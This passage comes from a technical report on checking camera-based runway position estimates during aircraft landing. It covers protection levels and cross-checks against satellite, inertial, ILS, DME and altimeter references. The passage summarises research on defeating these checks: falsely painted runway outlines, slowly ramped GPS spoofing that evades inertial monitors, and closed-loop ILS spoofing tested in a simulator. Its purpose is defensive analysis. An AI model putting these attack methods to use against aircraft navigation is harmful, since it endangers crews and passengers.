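The check most clearly needs information from another source when an airport has parallel runways. If two have the same dimensions, the camera can lock on to the wrong one and the fit will still be perfect. The first version of LARD contained only airports with a single runway, and Valentin and colleagues also cropped each image around its runway in advance, so their test did not cover choosing between runways. Bougacha and colleagues note that airports with two or more runways handle 80 percent of commercial traffic. Their definition of a valid approach allows the aircraft to be 3 degrees off the centerline, which is 314 m at 6 km, so the same position could easily also count as a valid approach to a parallel runway 200 m away.

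An outside position resolves this. A satellite position accurate to a few tens of meters is enough to distinguish runways 200 m apart. The buildings around the runway can also help, as the 2022 patent application suggests.

The corner check can't always distinguish runways of different dimensions, because it tests shape and not size. Of the runways listed for *PASS*, the one at Shanghai Pudong is 3,800 m long and 60 m wide, and the one at Mykonos is almost exactly half that in both dimensions, at 1,902 m by 30 m. An aircraft with the Shanghai runway in its database and the Mykonos runway in view would get a nearly perfect fit, but its estimated distance and height would be twice the true values. No crew would confuse these two airports, but a large airport may well have a narrow runway beside a wide one.

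Taxiways are the obvious candidates. Suppose a taxiway 25 m wide runs the full 3 km beside the runway in the earlier example. If the network marks the ends of the taxiway as the runway's corners, the shape is badly wrong and $q$ reaches about 19, so the alarm is almost certain to go off. But taxiways have junctions and crossings that the network could mistake for an end. If it marks a 1.5 km stretch of the taxiway, the shape matches the runway's and the calculated height is double the true one.

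*Autonomous infrared-based guidance system for approach and landing* (2004), from the German aerospace center DLR, describes a simpler system that calculates the aircraft's relative height using the runway's width as the only known dimension. It needs no surveyed corners or calibrated camera, but any taxiway would mislead it. On a strip half as wide as expected, it would report twice the height. In either system, a radar altimeter would reveal the error, even without an outside position, as long as the ground before the runway is reasonably level.

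A displaced threshold is a landing threshold that lies some distance beyond the start of the pavement, often because of obstacles on the approach. Suppose the displacement is 300 m and the network marks the start of the pavement instead. The aircraft would then aim 300 m short and, on a 3-degree path, fly about 16 m too low over whatever the displacement was meant to clear. At 1 km, the corner check would raise an alarm a little over 40 percent of the time. The same mismatch arises if the airport moves the threshold and the database still has the old one. An outside position accurate to a few tens of meters along the approach would expose the network's mistake. It would not help with an outdated database if the monitor interpreted the position using the old coordinates. The monitor would then report a conflict even though the camera showed the new threshold correctly, and the crew would need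 current runway information to know which was right.

Detecting deliberately altered markings requires the most precise independent position. An attacker who moves a single far corner by a few meters will probably cause an alarm, but one who moves the whole outline 10 m sideways leaves no residual. To detect that shift, the monitor would have to compare the camera's offset with one from another source, and the two-source test in the earlier example would catch a 10 m difference only about a third of the time.

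The monitor cannot check the camera's position estimate against the surveyed runway alone, because the camera system already used the surveyed runway to calculate that estimate. The monitor also needs a second source, such as the GPS data that the C2Land system's software compared with the camera data.

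## Protection levels: bounding the error that goes undetected

The position may be wrong even when a cross-check raises no alarm. Aircraft that navigate by satellite therefore calculate how large an undetected error could be, and use the position only if that figure is small enough for the operation. Bruvik and colleagues adapted this calculation to a runway camera in 2026. Their bound covers an accidental fault at one corner of the runway, but not an attack that moves all four.

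### Integrity risk, alert limit and protection level

Integrity risk is the probability that the navigation error exceeds the alert limit (the largest error acceptable for the operation) without a timely alarm. A protection level is a bound on the navigation error, computed in flight. Under a stated fault model, the probability that the error exceeds this bound undetected is no greater than a stated value.

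The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) lists the international requirements for a Category I approach, in which the pilots must see the runway by a decision height of 60 m or more. (EGNOS is a European service that broadcasts corrections and warnings for GPS.)

| Requirement | Category I approach |
|---|---|
| Horizontal alert limit | 40 m |
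| Vertical alert limit | 10 to 35 m |
| Integrity risk | 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Time to alert | 6 seconds |
| Horizontal accuracy, 95 percent of the time | 16 m |
| Vertical accuracy, 95 percent of the time | 4 to 6 m |

An aircraft cannot measure its own navigation error, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit. If the protection level is larger, the system is treated as unavailable, even if the position happens to be accurate. If it is smaller, the aircraft may continue. The danger is an error that exceeds both values without triggering an alert.

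Official definitions can make the bound sound firmer than it is. The FAA's *WAAS/GPS Terms and Definitions*, which covers the American counterpart of EGNOS, describes the horizontal protection level as the radius of a region "assured to contain the indicated horizontal position". But the radius, as the document goes on to say, depends on the error estimates that the service provides, so the bound is wrong if those estimates are wrong.

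### From satellites to cameras

The first attempts to bring cameras into this framework used them to support satellite navigation. Vision-Aided RAIM, the 2015 method described earlier, measured the aircraft's position relative to a landmark on the ground and converted it into artificial distance measurements, as if the landmark were an extra satellite. The receiver could then apply its usual tests to all the measurements together. The EU-Japan VISION project, which includes the system by Watanabe, Manecy and colleagues, instead used the camera as a backup.

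*Integrity of Visual Navigation* reviewed this work in 2022 and found that most methods either trusted the camera or monitored its errors only after converting them into another quantity, such as an artificial distance. Camera faults can therefore go undetected. In one of the reviewed studies, on road vehicles, the combined position was at times less accurate than the satellite position alone.

The survey also explains why satellite methods cannot be applied directly to vision. A satellite receiver searches for a signal whose exact structure is known. A camera records whatever is in front of it, and software has to find the useful features and match them to the map. The software can measure a feature accurately and still match it to the wrong landmark. Feature detectors also make systematic errors, sometimes on more than half of the points in an image, and averaging repeated measurements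 does not remove them. The solver may also converge on a wrong pose whose residuals are nearly as small as those of the right one.

Errors shared by many measurements are particularly hard to detect. Motion blur, for example, can move many features in the same direction, and the residuals may then show little sign of it. A rule that discards the minority can make the error worse, because if 60 percent of the measurements have the same large bias, the rule discards the good ones. This pattern is unlikely to arise by accident, but an attacker who redraws a runway produces it automatically.

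### How the camera bound works

Bruvik and colleagues start from the same residual test that Valentin and colleagues used, and ask how wrong the pose could be when the test passes. They treat the relation between pose and pixels as linear near the estimated pose:

$$z = H\beta + v + f$$

Here $z$ contains the differences between the detected keypoints and the positions that the estimated pose predicts, each divided by its standard deviation. The pose error is $\beta$, and $H$ describes how a change in pose affects each pixel coordinate. The term $v$ is ordinary noise, and $f$ is the fault. Part of the fault becomes pose error, and only the rest stays in the residual.

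The calculation needs a list of fault hypotheses, each a set of keypoints that might be wrong by any amount in any direction. The test works only if the remaining keypoints can determine the pose by themselves. Each keypoint supplies two coordinates and the pose has six unknowns, so at least three keypoints must be fault-free. With four corners, the method can therefore monitor only one faulty corner at a time.

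For each hypothesis, the software looks for the fault that does the most damage while leaving the least evidence. It measures this with a slope:

$$g_{S,j} = \frac{\left| e_j^\top H^{+} f \right|}{\left\lVert (I - HH^{+})\,f \right\rVert}$$

The numerator is the pose error that a fault in the set of keypoints $S$ causes along axis $j$, and the denominator is the residual it leaves. $H^{+}$ is the matrix that turns measurements into the best-fitting pose, and $e_j$ selects axis $j$. In the earlier example, with the camera 1 km from a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, the worst fault for distance is a sideways shift of a near corner. The only sign that the resulting distance is false is a slight mismatch in the width of the far end. The slope is about 61 m of distance error for each standard deviation of residual.

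Bruvik and colleagues next find the largest fault that the test is still likely to miss. They allow a total integrity risk of 1 in 100,000, half for ordinary noise and half for faults. They assume that each corner has a fault probability of 1 in 10,000, so the chance of a fault at exactly one of the four corners is about 4 in 10,000. The monitor may therefore miss such a fault about 1.2 percent of the time without exceeding the risk allowed for faults. With the alarm threshold at 4.8, a fault missed at that rate has a residual size $\bar{\lambda}$ of about 7 standard deviations.

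Finally, the software adds a margin for ordinary noise:

$$PL_j = \left(\max_S g_{S,j}\right)\bar{\lambda} + k\,\sigma_j$$

In this example, the noise in the estimated distance has a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of about 3.8 m, and the multiplier $k$ is about 4.6. The fault term is therefore about 425 m and the noise term only 17 m, for a total of about 440 m. This agrees with the published result of more than 400 m.

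In this calculation, the corner would have to move about 160 pixels to cause an error of 425 m, and the near end of the runway is only 368 pixels wide. The linear approximation is rough for a change that large, and Bruvik and colleagues say their bound holds only as far as the approximation does.

### How large the bound is

The simulation uses four corners and a noise of 1 pixel. At 2 km from the runway, the along-track bound, which limits the error in distance along the runway axis, exceeds 700 m. The cross-track and vertical bounds are between 24 and 52 m. The camera alone is therefore far from meeting the Category I limits, even with pixel errors as small as those of the best runway networks.

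If another instrument supplies the aircraft's attitude, the bounds at 2 km fall to below 140 m along-track, about 2.5 m cross-track and about 6 m vertically. The last two are comfortably within the Category I limits. The along-track bound still exceeds the 40 m horizontal limit, but along-track error matters less for staying on the descent path because 140 m along the track corresponds to only about 7 m of height on a 3-degree path.

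These figures are for an exactly known attitude. At 2 km, a heading error of 0.1 degrees would move the estimated position sideways by about 4 m, which exceeds the 2.5 m bound. A practical design would need a larger bound to account for such errors.

Adding keypoints also tightens the bound. At 1 km, with the camera estimating the full pose, going from 4 keypoints to 20 cuts the along-track bound from more than 400 m to about 32 m, and 30 keypoints bring it below 26 m. Most of the improvement comes from the fault term. With points all along the edges, a single misplaced corner no longer fits the line through its neighbors, so it can't shift the estimate much without leaving a residual. When the number of keypoints $n$ is large, the fault term shrinks in proportion to $n^{-3/4}$ and the noise term in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$.

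The simulated noise is independent across keypoints. Neighboring points on a real runway edge may well share errors, for instance from glare or a worn line, in which case 30 points would provide less information than 30 independent measurements. Bruvik and colleagues have so far tested the method only on simulated geometry and plan to validate it on LARD images.

Their risk allowance is also generous, at 50 times the Category I figure of 2 in 10 million. Using the stricter figure in the same formula would raise the four-corner bounds by only about a fifth. Faults that the method cannot monitor are a larger problem. If each corner has an independent fault probability of 1 in 10,000, the probability that two or more fail together is 6 in 100 million, almost a third of the Category I allowance. At 2 in 10,000, it would exceed the whole allowance, and the method could give no finite bound. Nobody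 has yet measured the real fault rate. Satellite operators have years of fault records, but Bruvik and colleagues had no comparable data for neural networks and left measuring the rate to future work.

### One attacker and four corners

The formula for the probability of a fault combination assumes that corners fail independently:

$$P(H_S) = p^{|S|}(1-p)^{n-|S|}$$

If the four corners fail independently, each with a probability $p$ of 1 in 10,000, the probability that all four fail together is about $10^{-16}$, which the method can safely ignore. But someone who paints a false outline beside the real one, or covers part of the runway, can move all four corners at once. If such an attack has happened and the network follows the false markings, the probability of four simultaneous errors is close to 1. Multiplying the four individual probabilities can't estimate how often this happens, because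 the errors share a cause.

The calculation should include the probability of an attack. If one approach in a million were to a runway altered in this way, and the resulting error exceeded the alert limit without an alarm, the integrity risk would be five times the Category I allowance. To stay within the allowance, successful attacks could affect at most one approach in five million. An airport might plausibly achieve this through inspections and security, but the camera's software cannot verify that it has.

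Independence between corner faults is doubtful even without an attacker. Bruvik and colleagues give the example of a misidentified runway edge, which involves the corners at both ends. The error in Valentin and colleagues' test, a far end that appears 184 m too close, also involves two corners. The four-corner bound covers only single-corner faults, so it covers neither error. Each error has a single cause, so squaring the single-corner probability is likely to make it look much rarer than it is. Locking on to a parallel runway moves all four corners in the same way as a false outline would.

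A false outline can also cause an undetected error larger than the protection level. Suppose an aircraft with known attitude is 60 m above the runway, at the Category I decision height, and the camera sees an outline one seventh smaller than the real runway in both length and width. The corners fit perfectly, so there is no residual to reveal the error, and the camera system reports a height of 70 m. In the simulation, the vertical protection level was already about 6 m at 2 km and shrank as the aircraft came closer. The 10 m error therefore exceeds the protection level and reaches the strictest vertical alert limit. If the crew relied on the camera for height, they would be at 51 m when it showed 60 m.

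Adding keypoints along the edges does not solve this, because the false outline moves them too. The extra keypoints lower the protection level, which makes the camera available on more approaches, including attacked ones. Knowing the attitude is more useful, because two sound corners are then enough to determine the position. Four corners are then enough, in principle, to monitor for two faulty ones. But if all the keypoints are faulty, having more of them does not help.

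The network's reported uncertainties are a further weakness, since they come from the same image as the keypoints. Valentin and colleagues warn that a network can be very confident and badly wrong when an image differs from its training data. The protection level is proportional to the pixel uncertainty, so if altered markings led the network to report half its usual uncertainty, the bound would halve too. The lower uncertainty would also make the residual test more sensitive, which would partly compensate if the errors were scattered, but the test would still miss a consistent false outline.

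### What a protection level promises

A defender of protection levels can reply that the mathematics is still correct, because a protection level is conditional on its fault model. If faults come from the stated list with the stated probabilities, the error will rarely exceed the bound without being detected. Bruvik and colleagues acknowledge that there is no finite bound without such a list.

The reply is correct, but it limits how the protection level can be used. A protection level of 6 m is evidence about accidental errors and should not be presented as evidence that an attacker cannot cause a 10 m error. Satellite navigation shows how easily the two can be confused. The European Union's document says that EGNOS protects users from satellite failures and faulty corrections. It then lists situations that can degrade the service, including deliberate jamming and spoofing, and states that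 integrity "is not compromised" in any of them. The symptoms it gives for interference are poorer accuracy and loss of service, which fairly describes jamming. A successful spoofing attack can instead leave the receiver with a steady but false position, reported with high confidence. The document leaves the control of such interference to local authorities.

For approaches with a vertical alert limit above 10 m, the same document limits the probability of a vertical error over 15 m in degraded conditions to 1 in 100,000 per 150 seconds. Whether a system meets that limit depends partly on how often failures occur. The frequency of attacks is unknown and may depend on how attractive the target is.

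### Bounding an attack without a probability

A designer could avoid the unknown number by assuming that the attack is certain. For a single corner, the resulting increase in the bound is tolerable. The monitor is then allowed to miss the fault only about 5 times in a million instead of 1.2 percent of the time, which raises $\bar{\lambda}$ from about 7 to about 9 and the along-track bound in the 1 km example from about 440 m to about 575 m. The bound therefore depends only mildly on how probable a listed fault is, and much more on whether the fault is on the list. Adding "all four corners move together" to the list makes the bound infinite unless the designer assigns that fault a probability low enough to ignore.

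Other researchers have tried to do without fault probabilities. *Robust GPS-Vision Localization via Integrity-Driven Landmark Attention* calculates position bounds for vehicles in cities and allows several satellite and camera measurements to be faulty at once. It requires only the range of errors expected from healthy measurements. When a measurement's recent residuals fall outside that range, the method widens its error bound and may exclude the measurement. This suits an attack better than a fixed fault rate does, because it makes no assumption about how often faults occur. But the method still relies on residuals, so an internally consistent false outline would not cause it to widen the bounds. Bruvik and colleagues also cite work that uses formal verification to certify camera-based pose estimates, including one study on landing. They note that these guarantees do not provide a protection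 level that an operator could compare with an alert limit.

An independent reference source gives a simpler worst-case bound. If the cross-check raises no alarm, the camera's offset $y_c$ is within the threshold $T$ of the satellite offset $y_s$. The camera's error $e_c$ therefore cannot be larger than the threshold plus the satellite error $e_s$:

$$|e_c| \le |y_c - y_s| + |e_s| \le T + |e_s|$$

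In the earlier two-source example, the threshold was 11 m and the satellite error had a standard deviation of 1.5 m. If the errors are Gaussian, the satellite offset is wrong by more than 7.8 m in about 2 of 10 million comparisons. The camera's lateral error can therefore exceed 19 m (11 + 7.8, rounded up) without an alarm no more often than this, whatever the attacker does to the runway, the light or the image. This bound is less than half the Category I horizontal limit, and calculating it requires neither a probability of attack nor a list of camera faults.

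The bound does not cover the first comparisons after an attack begins if the aircraft acts on the camera before the monitor has responded, and it covers distance and height only if the monitor compares those too. It also depends entirely on the satellite position. A spoofed signal that is 30 m off would raise the permitted camera error to 41 m, just over the horizontal limit. Rare large errors in a properly working receiver also matter, and a Gaussian model may understate them. The designer no longer has to predict what an attacker might do to the camera, but has to show that the reference is accurate and that the same attacker cannot interfere with it.

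## Inertial, satellite, radio and radar references for checking the camera

An independent satellite position can limit how far an attacked camera leads an aircraft off course, but only while that position is accurate and genuine. The aircraft's other instruments can also help check the camera, but each measures only part of the pose, and most depend on outside information that may be wrong. *NAVISP-EL1-016 GNSS/non-GNSS Sensor Fusion for Resilience* (2021), a European Space Agency study of sensors for satellite-based approaches, lists three such dependencies: the inertial unit needs a starting point, the radar altimeter needs a terrain database, and the barometric altimeter needs a pressure setting.

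The errors in the table are typical values for equipment in good order, except for the ILS figures, which are limits from international standards.

| Reference | What it measures | Error near the runway | What else it needs | How it fails | How someone could attack it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial navigation | Attitude, and changes in velocity and position | Heading about 0.05°; position error grows with time | A trusted starting position and velocity | Drift | Indirectly, through a false satellite position that corrects it |
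| Satellite navigation with augmentation | Position on all three axes | 1 to 2 m horizontally, somewhat more vertically | Surveyed runway coordinates | Blocked or reflected signals, satellite faults | Jamming or spoofing |
| ILS | Angles from the centerline and the descent path | Category I: 10.5 m sideways at the threshold, about 4.5 m vertically at a height of 60 m | Distance, to convert angles to meters | Reflections, transmitter faults | Jamming or spoofing |
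| Radar altimeter | Height above the ground directly below | About 1 m | A terrain profile | Interference, false echoes | Jamming or a false echo |
| Barometric altimeter | Air pressure, converted to altitude | About 8 m per hectopascal of pressure error | The local pressure setting | Wrong setting, unusual temperature | A false pressure setting |

### Inertial navigation: error grows with time

An inertial unit adds up the accelerations it measures to get velocity, and adds up the velocities to get position, so small sensor errors accumulate. Over a few minutes, the horizontal position error is roughly

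$$e(t) \approx e_0 + v_0 t + \tfrac{1}{2} b t^2 + \tfrac{1}{6} g\,\omega\,t^3$$

where $e_0$ and $v_0$ are the position and velocity errors at the last trusted fix, $b$ is a constant accelerometer error, $\omega$ is the gyroscope drift and $g$ is gravity. The last term arises because a drifting gyroscope slowly tilts the unit's computed horizontal. Part of gravity then appears as a sideways acceleration.

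*Kalman Filter-based INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Aircraft* assumes a very good inertial unit, with an accelerometer error of $10^{-5}\,g$ and a gyroscope drift of 0.01 degrees per hour. These cause position errors of about 1.1 m and 0.3 m after 150 seconds, and about 18 m and 17 m after ten minutes. An initial velocity error of 0.1 m/s adds 15 m in 150 seconds, so over a short outage the accuracy of the last fix matters more than that of the sensors.

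Height is a special case because gravity weakens with altitude. If the estimated height is too great, the inertial unit subtracts too little gravity and calculates a further climb, so the error multiplies by about 2.7 every nine and a half minutes. Thys and colleagues include a barometric altimeter in their design to limit this error.

Attitude is the inertial unit's most useful measurement for checking a camera. The unit finds north by sensing the earth's rotation, and at 45 degrees latitude a gyroscope error of 0.01 degrees per hour shifts the heading by about 0.05 degrees. This heading would easily expose the false yaw of 0.57 degrees in the earlier runway example, but the false yaw of 0.14 degrees is much closer to the limit of what it can detect.

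*Accuracy bounds of inertial-vision aircraft guidance during a precision approach* (2025), from Safran and the French civil aviation university ENAC, combines a runway camera with an inertial unit of the same gyroscope quality, a barometric altimeter and a satellite receiver. It evaluates accuracy using bounds that should contain the error 95 percent of the time. The system consistently met the Category I accuracy requirements when satellite navigation lasted until the final approach segment. After a long satellite outage, the camera reduced the accumulated drift but did not always bring the errors back within the requirements.

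An attacker cannot jam an inertial unit by radio, but most aircraft use satellite positions to correct inertial drift, so a false satellite position can enter the inertial solution. Similarly, once the software uses the camera to correct the inertial position, the two will tend to agree even if the camera is wrong. A monitor therefore needs a separate inertial solution that the camera has not corrected.

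### Satellite navigation and augmentation

Satellite navigation is the only reference in the table that directly gives all three position coordinates. Its vertical error is usually larger than its horizontal error because every usable satellite is above the aircraft, and there are no measurements from below to balance them.

Augmentation systems remove much of the ordinary error in satellite positioning. Space-based systems such as EGNOS and WAAS use a network of ground receivers at known positions to measure satellite and atmospheric errors, then send corrections through geostationary satellites. Ground-based systems put the receivers at the airport and send corrections by local radio. Both can also warn of a faulty satellite.

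Neither kind of augmentation is designed to protect an aircraft from a false signal aimed at it. The ground receivers may be hundreds of kilometers away and still receiving the genuine satellites, so they don't detect the false signal, and the aircraft applies correct adjustments to false measurements. Airliners have already encountered spoofing in service.

### Using inertial data to detect satellite spoofing

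Inertial data can expose a false satellite position because the attacker has to imitate every movement of the aircraft. If a gust lifts the aircraft slightly, the inertial unit measures the movement at once, and a false signal that shows a smooth descent will not match it.

The autopilot's response to a false position can create another disagreement between the inertial unit and the false signal. If the false position makes the aircraft appear too high, the autopilot descends. The inertial unit measures that maneuver, but the false signal does not reflect it unless the attacker has allowed for it. In earlier work, Tanıl and colleagues found that this response significantly improved detection even without gusts.

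Their later study gives the attacker a major advantage by assuming that someone on the ground tracks the aircraft in real time and adjusts the false signal to its movements. The attacker also knows the error characteristics of the aircraft's sensors. The monitor predicts each satellite measurement from inertial data and calculates the residual $\gamma_i$. It then adds up the residuals over time:

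$$q_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i^\top S_i^{-1}\gamma_i$$

where $S_i$ is the expected covariance of the residual. This is the combined residual test described earlier, extended over successive measurements.

The attacker's best strategy is to start with a small error and increase it slowly. The software that combines the sensor data continually estimates the inertial unit's errors, and it can mistake a slow enough attack for drift in that unit. The software then corrects the inertial data in the wrong direction, which makes the rest of the attack harder to detect.

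Tanıl and colleagues calculated the worst case for a Boeing 747 descending at 63 m/s, with a vertical alert limit of 10 m and two satellite measurements per second. If the attacker tracked the aircraft perfectly, an attack shorter than 135 seconds had less than a 1 in 10 million chance of causing an undetected error above the limit. At 140 seconds, the chance was about 6 in a million, and it approached certainty as the attack grew longer.

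These probabilities assume an attack is under way, so they don't depend on an estimate of how often attacks occur. They also show that time is important. At 63 m/s, the aircraft covers about 8.5 km in 135 seconds, slightly less than the 150-second approach that Thys and colleagues assume. The monitor is therefore strongest against an attack that starts late in the approach. The calculation also assumes the sensors were working correctly before the attack, so it doesn't cover an attacker who has already corrupted the inertial solution en route.

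Imperfect tracking greatly reduces the risk. With random altitude-tracking errors above 4 mm, the risk stayed below 1 in a billion for all attack lengths shown, up to more than 200 seconds. Tanıl and colleagues consider more accurate tracking unrealistic with existing laser, radar or camera systems.

The 4 mm figure may be optimistic because the model treats each tracking error as independent of the last, which makes the false position jitter in a way that a large aircraft cannot. Real trackers also have slowly changing errors, which leave less evidence of spoofing. The study calculated error statistics without a flight test. It is good evidence that inertial data makes spoofing much harder, but weaker evidence for any particular tolerance in millimeters.

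### Authenticated satellite signals

Another defense is to make satellite signals harder to forge. Europe's Galileo satellite system put its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication into operation in July 2025. The satellites broadcast cryptographic data that lets a receiver check whether the navigation message came from Galileo. GPS does not yet offer civilian users a comparable regular service, but the US Air Force has an experimental satellite in orbit to test Chimera, a proposed authentication service for GPS.

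This has had little effect on landings so far. Most large airliners use GPS with onboard integrity monitoring (RAIM) and inertial data, and their receivers do not process Galileo's authentication data. Only a minority use space-based augmentation, and aviation bodies are still developing standards for authenticating its messages.

Authenticating the navigation message, which tells the receiver where the satellites are, would not prove that the signal arrived directly. Sathaye, Schepers and colleagues (2019) point out in *Wireless Attacks on Aircraft Instrument Landing Systems* that an attacker could relay genuine signals with false delays. They suggest methods that verify distance through a two-way exchange, but these would need new equipment, and it is unclear whether they could serve many aircraft at once.

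Authentication still helps a camera monitor by ruling out simpler forgeries. The monitor should treat it as evidence of where the message came from, and use inertial data to check whether the resulting position is plausible.

### The instrument landing system: error shrinks with distance

The ILS transmits two overlapping signals for each direction of guidance. The receiver compares their strengths to measure the aircraft's angle from the centerline or descent path. The localizer antenna, which provides sideways guidance, stands beyond the far end of the runway, and the glideslope antenna, which provides vertical guidance, stands beside the touchdown zone.

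An angular error $\delta$ causes a position error of about $D\tan\delta$, where $D$ is the distance to the antenna. If the localizer antenna is 3.3 km beyond the threshold, an error of 0.1 degrees amounts to 23 m laterally when the aircraft is 10 km before the threshold and nearly 6 m at the threshold. The vertical error shrinks much further because the glide slope antenna is near the touchdown point. If that antenna is 300 m past the threshold, the same angular error causes a vertical error that falls from 18 m to about half a meter.

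The ILS is independent of satellite navigation, which makes it a valuable third source. But it may not be available, because authorities are gradually reducing conventional radio aids to a minimum network intended for large satellite outages, according to Thys and colleagues. The ILS also has no authentication, and Sathaye and colleagues note that adding cryptography would not stop someone from recording and replaying a genuine signal.

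The researchers tested an ILS attack by connecting their signal equipment to X-Plane, a flight simulator that the FAA accepts for training in certified configurations. The simulator's autoland function flew approaches to a medium-sized US airport. A constant false reading would have looked suspicious because the cockpit needle would not have moved when the aircraft turned. The attack therefore used a closed loop, in which a program tracked the simulated aircraft's position and continually adjusted the false guidance so that the needle responded as it would on a normal approach.

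The team ran five automatic landings at each setting. False localizer angles of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 degrees put the aircraft about 18, 35 and 52 m from the centerline at touchdown. The readings showed no abrupt changes. These offsets match the geometry of an aircraft steering toward a point about 2 km beyond touchdown, so the same angle would cause a larger offset on a longer runway.

The vertical result is harder to interpret. Changing the descent angle from 3.0 to 2.9 degrees caused a touchdown almost 800 m beyond the intended zone. At a height of 60 m, that change in angle corresponds to only 2 m of height, or about 40 m along the path. Most of the 800 m probably came from how the simulator's autoland function handled the final part of the landing, so the figure may not apply to a real autopilot.

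Sathaye and colleagues did not test a real aircraft, and they list antenna placement and cockpit displays among the effects they could not measure. They add in their presentation slides that pilots have other systems for recovering if they notice the attack in time. Pilots may have little time to notice it on some Category III approaches, where the decision height is 15 m.

A working camera could help here. If the sideways errors of the camera and the ILS each had a standard deviation of 2 m, the false-alarm rate used earlier would put the threshold at 12.5 m. A single comparison would then catch the 18 m offset about 97 percent of the time. But low cloud and fog, which make the ILS most necessary, can also block the camera's view.

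### Adding distance from radio beacons

The ILS does not give a continuous distance to the runway. Older installations have marker beacons at a few fixed points, but these are disappearing. Distance measuring equipment (DME) provides a continuous distance. The aircraft sends a signal to a ground station and uses the time the reply takes to calculate its distance from the station. Distances from two stations can give a horizontal position.

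Öman Lundin, Kraïem and colleagues (2026), in *A hybrid navigation control solution for autonomous approach and landing*, measured DME errors on four airliner flights. The ordinary noise had a standard deviation somewhat under 20 m, and errors were briefly larger when signals reflected off the ground or other objects. They then added DME to a design that combined a runway camera, inertial data and pressure altitude, and simulated six Boeing 747 landings at Toulouse.

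The camera network often failed to find the correct runway between 15 and 6 km away. It sometimes detected the parallel runway with enough confidence for the software to treat it as the intended one. Even so, with DME included, the reported errors stayed below 2 m for localizer deviation and 1 m for glide-path deviation.

The combined system could recover from natural mistakes in the simulation, but these results do not show that DME can detect a subtle attack. With an error of nearly 20 m, DME can help expose a runway hundreds of meters away but not a false outline 10 m to one side. The simulated landings also used some artificial DME stations, so real performance will depend on where the actual stations are.

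### Two altimeters that measure different things

The radar altimeter gives the height above the ground directly below, but the camera's height is relative to the runway, so the monitor has to allow for terrain:

$$h_{\text{runway}} = h_{\text{radar}} + z_{\text{ground}} - z_{\text{runway}}$$

Here $z_{\text{ground}}$ and $z_{\text{runway}}$ are the elevations of the ground below the aircraft and of the runway threshold. If the aircraft crosses a valley 20 m below runway level, the radar reading will be 20 m greater than the height above the runway. On sloping ground, the monitor also needs an accurate aircraft position, because a position error of 100 m along a 5 percent slope causes a height error of 5 m.

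Over well-mapped ground, radar height is very good for detecting a runway outline of the wrong size. In the earlier example, a false outline made the camera report a height of 70 m when the true height was 60 m. If the combined standard deviation of the camera and radar heights is 1.5 m, the alarm threshold is 6.6 m, and one comparison catches the error about 99 percent of the time. *Vision based navigation system for an aircraft in approach phase* (Kartikeyan and Steck, 2026) combines camera poses with simulated inertial and radar-altimeter data. That combination checks height well, but it has no independent measurement of sideways position once inertial drift becomes significant.

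A false radar height can be dangerous in itself because other systems use it. In 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam after one of its radar altimeters wrongly read minus 8 feet. The automatic throttle reduced engine power as if the aircraft were landing, and the crew did not recover in time.

The main regulatory concern with radar altimeters is interference from 5G mobile networks, some of which use frequencies close to the altimeters' 4.2 to 4.4 GHz band. In December 2021, the FAA restricted landings that depend on radar altimeters at US airports where 5G signals might interfere. Airlines then fitted filters or replacement units, and since February 2024 the FAA has required scheduled airliners in the contiguous United States to have altimeters that tolerate signals from the existing networks.

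Those altimeters may soon need replacing. A US law passed in July 2025 requires the Federal Communications Commission to auction at least another 100 MHz between 3.98 and 4.2 GHz, the range directly below the altimeter band. In January 2026, the FAA proposed a new standard for altimeters that could operate beside networks using those frequencies.

The 5G rules address transmitters on known neighboring frequencies. A filter can block those signals while letting the altimeter's own frequencies through, so it gives little protection against someone who deliberately transmits within the altimeter band. Compliance with the rules is therefore not evidence that an altimeter can resist attack.

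A barometric altimeter needs no radio signal to measure pressure, but the crew has to set the local air pressure. An error of 1 hectopascal in that setting changes the indicated altitude by about 8 m near sea level. Cold air also makes the altimeter read too high. In air 30 degrees Celsius colder than the standard atmosphere, an aircraft whose altimeter indicates 60 m above the runway is actually about 7 m lower.

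An attacker could exploit the pressure setting without touching the aircraft. Crews often receive it by voice radio, and Sathaye and colleagues cite real cases of false voice transmissions to aircraft. A controller's mistake in May 2022 shows the possible effect. The controller gave the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Paris a setting 10 hectopascals too high, and the aircraft descended more than 80 m too low, coming within about 2 m of the ground before climbing away. Its radar altimeter showed how close the ground was, so comparing it with the pressure altimeter could have exposed the problem earlier.

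### Which errors remain unchecked

The most important gap in an ILS check is that it can miss an error in the apparent size of the runway. If a false outline has the right shape but is one seventh too small, the camera overestimates both distance and height by about 17 percent, but the angles hardly change. At a true height of 60 m on a 3-degree path, the camera would overestimate its height by 10 m but still calculate a descent angle of about 3.1 degrees. The Category I standard allows the ILS descent angle itself to be off by more than 0.2 degrees, so the comparison could easily miss the difference.

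Adding a radar altimeter closes most of the gap. It exposes the false height, and if the descent angle is known, the measured height also gives an approximate distance. On a 3-degree path, each meter of height error produces about 19 m of distance error.

The table shows what several pairs of references can miss when a monitor compares them with the camera at one moment. Comparing successive images can expose more. For example, the undersized outline would make the aircraft appear to approach the runway 17 percent too fast.

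| References used to check the camera | Camera errors that may remain |
|---|---|
| Radar and barometric altimeters | Sideways offset, distance and heading |
| Radar altimeter and inertial unit | Sideways offset and distance, once the inertial position has drifted |
| ILS and barometric altimeter | Moderate errors in runway size, and heading |
| ILS and radar altimeter | Heading, and distance errors of a few tens of meters |
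| Satellite navigation and radar altimeter | Heading |
| Satellite navigation and inertial unit | Position errors that match a false satellite position, if that position has also corrupted the inertial solution |

Two altimeters provide redundancy only for height. A false outline 10 m to one side leaves the height unchanged, so neither can detect it. Satellite navigation detects sideways and distance errors but not a false heading, because a single antenna measures only position. The direction of travel is not a reliable substitute for heading in a crosswind, when the aircraft points partly into the wind.

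Sideways errors are hardest to check when satellite navigation fails at an airport without an ILS. The monitor must then compare the camera with an inertial position that grows less accurate over time. Suppose the two-source test starts with the earlier threshold of 11 m, and the inertial unit's sideways velocity is uncertain by 0.05 m/s. To keep the same false-alarm rate, the monitor must raise its threshold to about 17 m after one minute and 35 m after 150 seconds. By then, the camera could guide the aircraft off a 45 m wide runway without triggering an alarm.

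## Checks over time: motion between frames and the limits of flight

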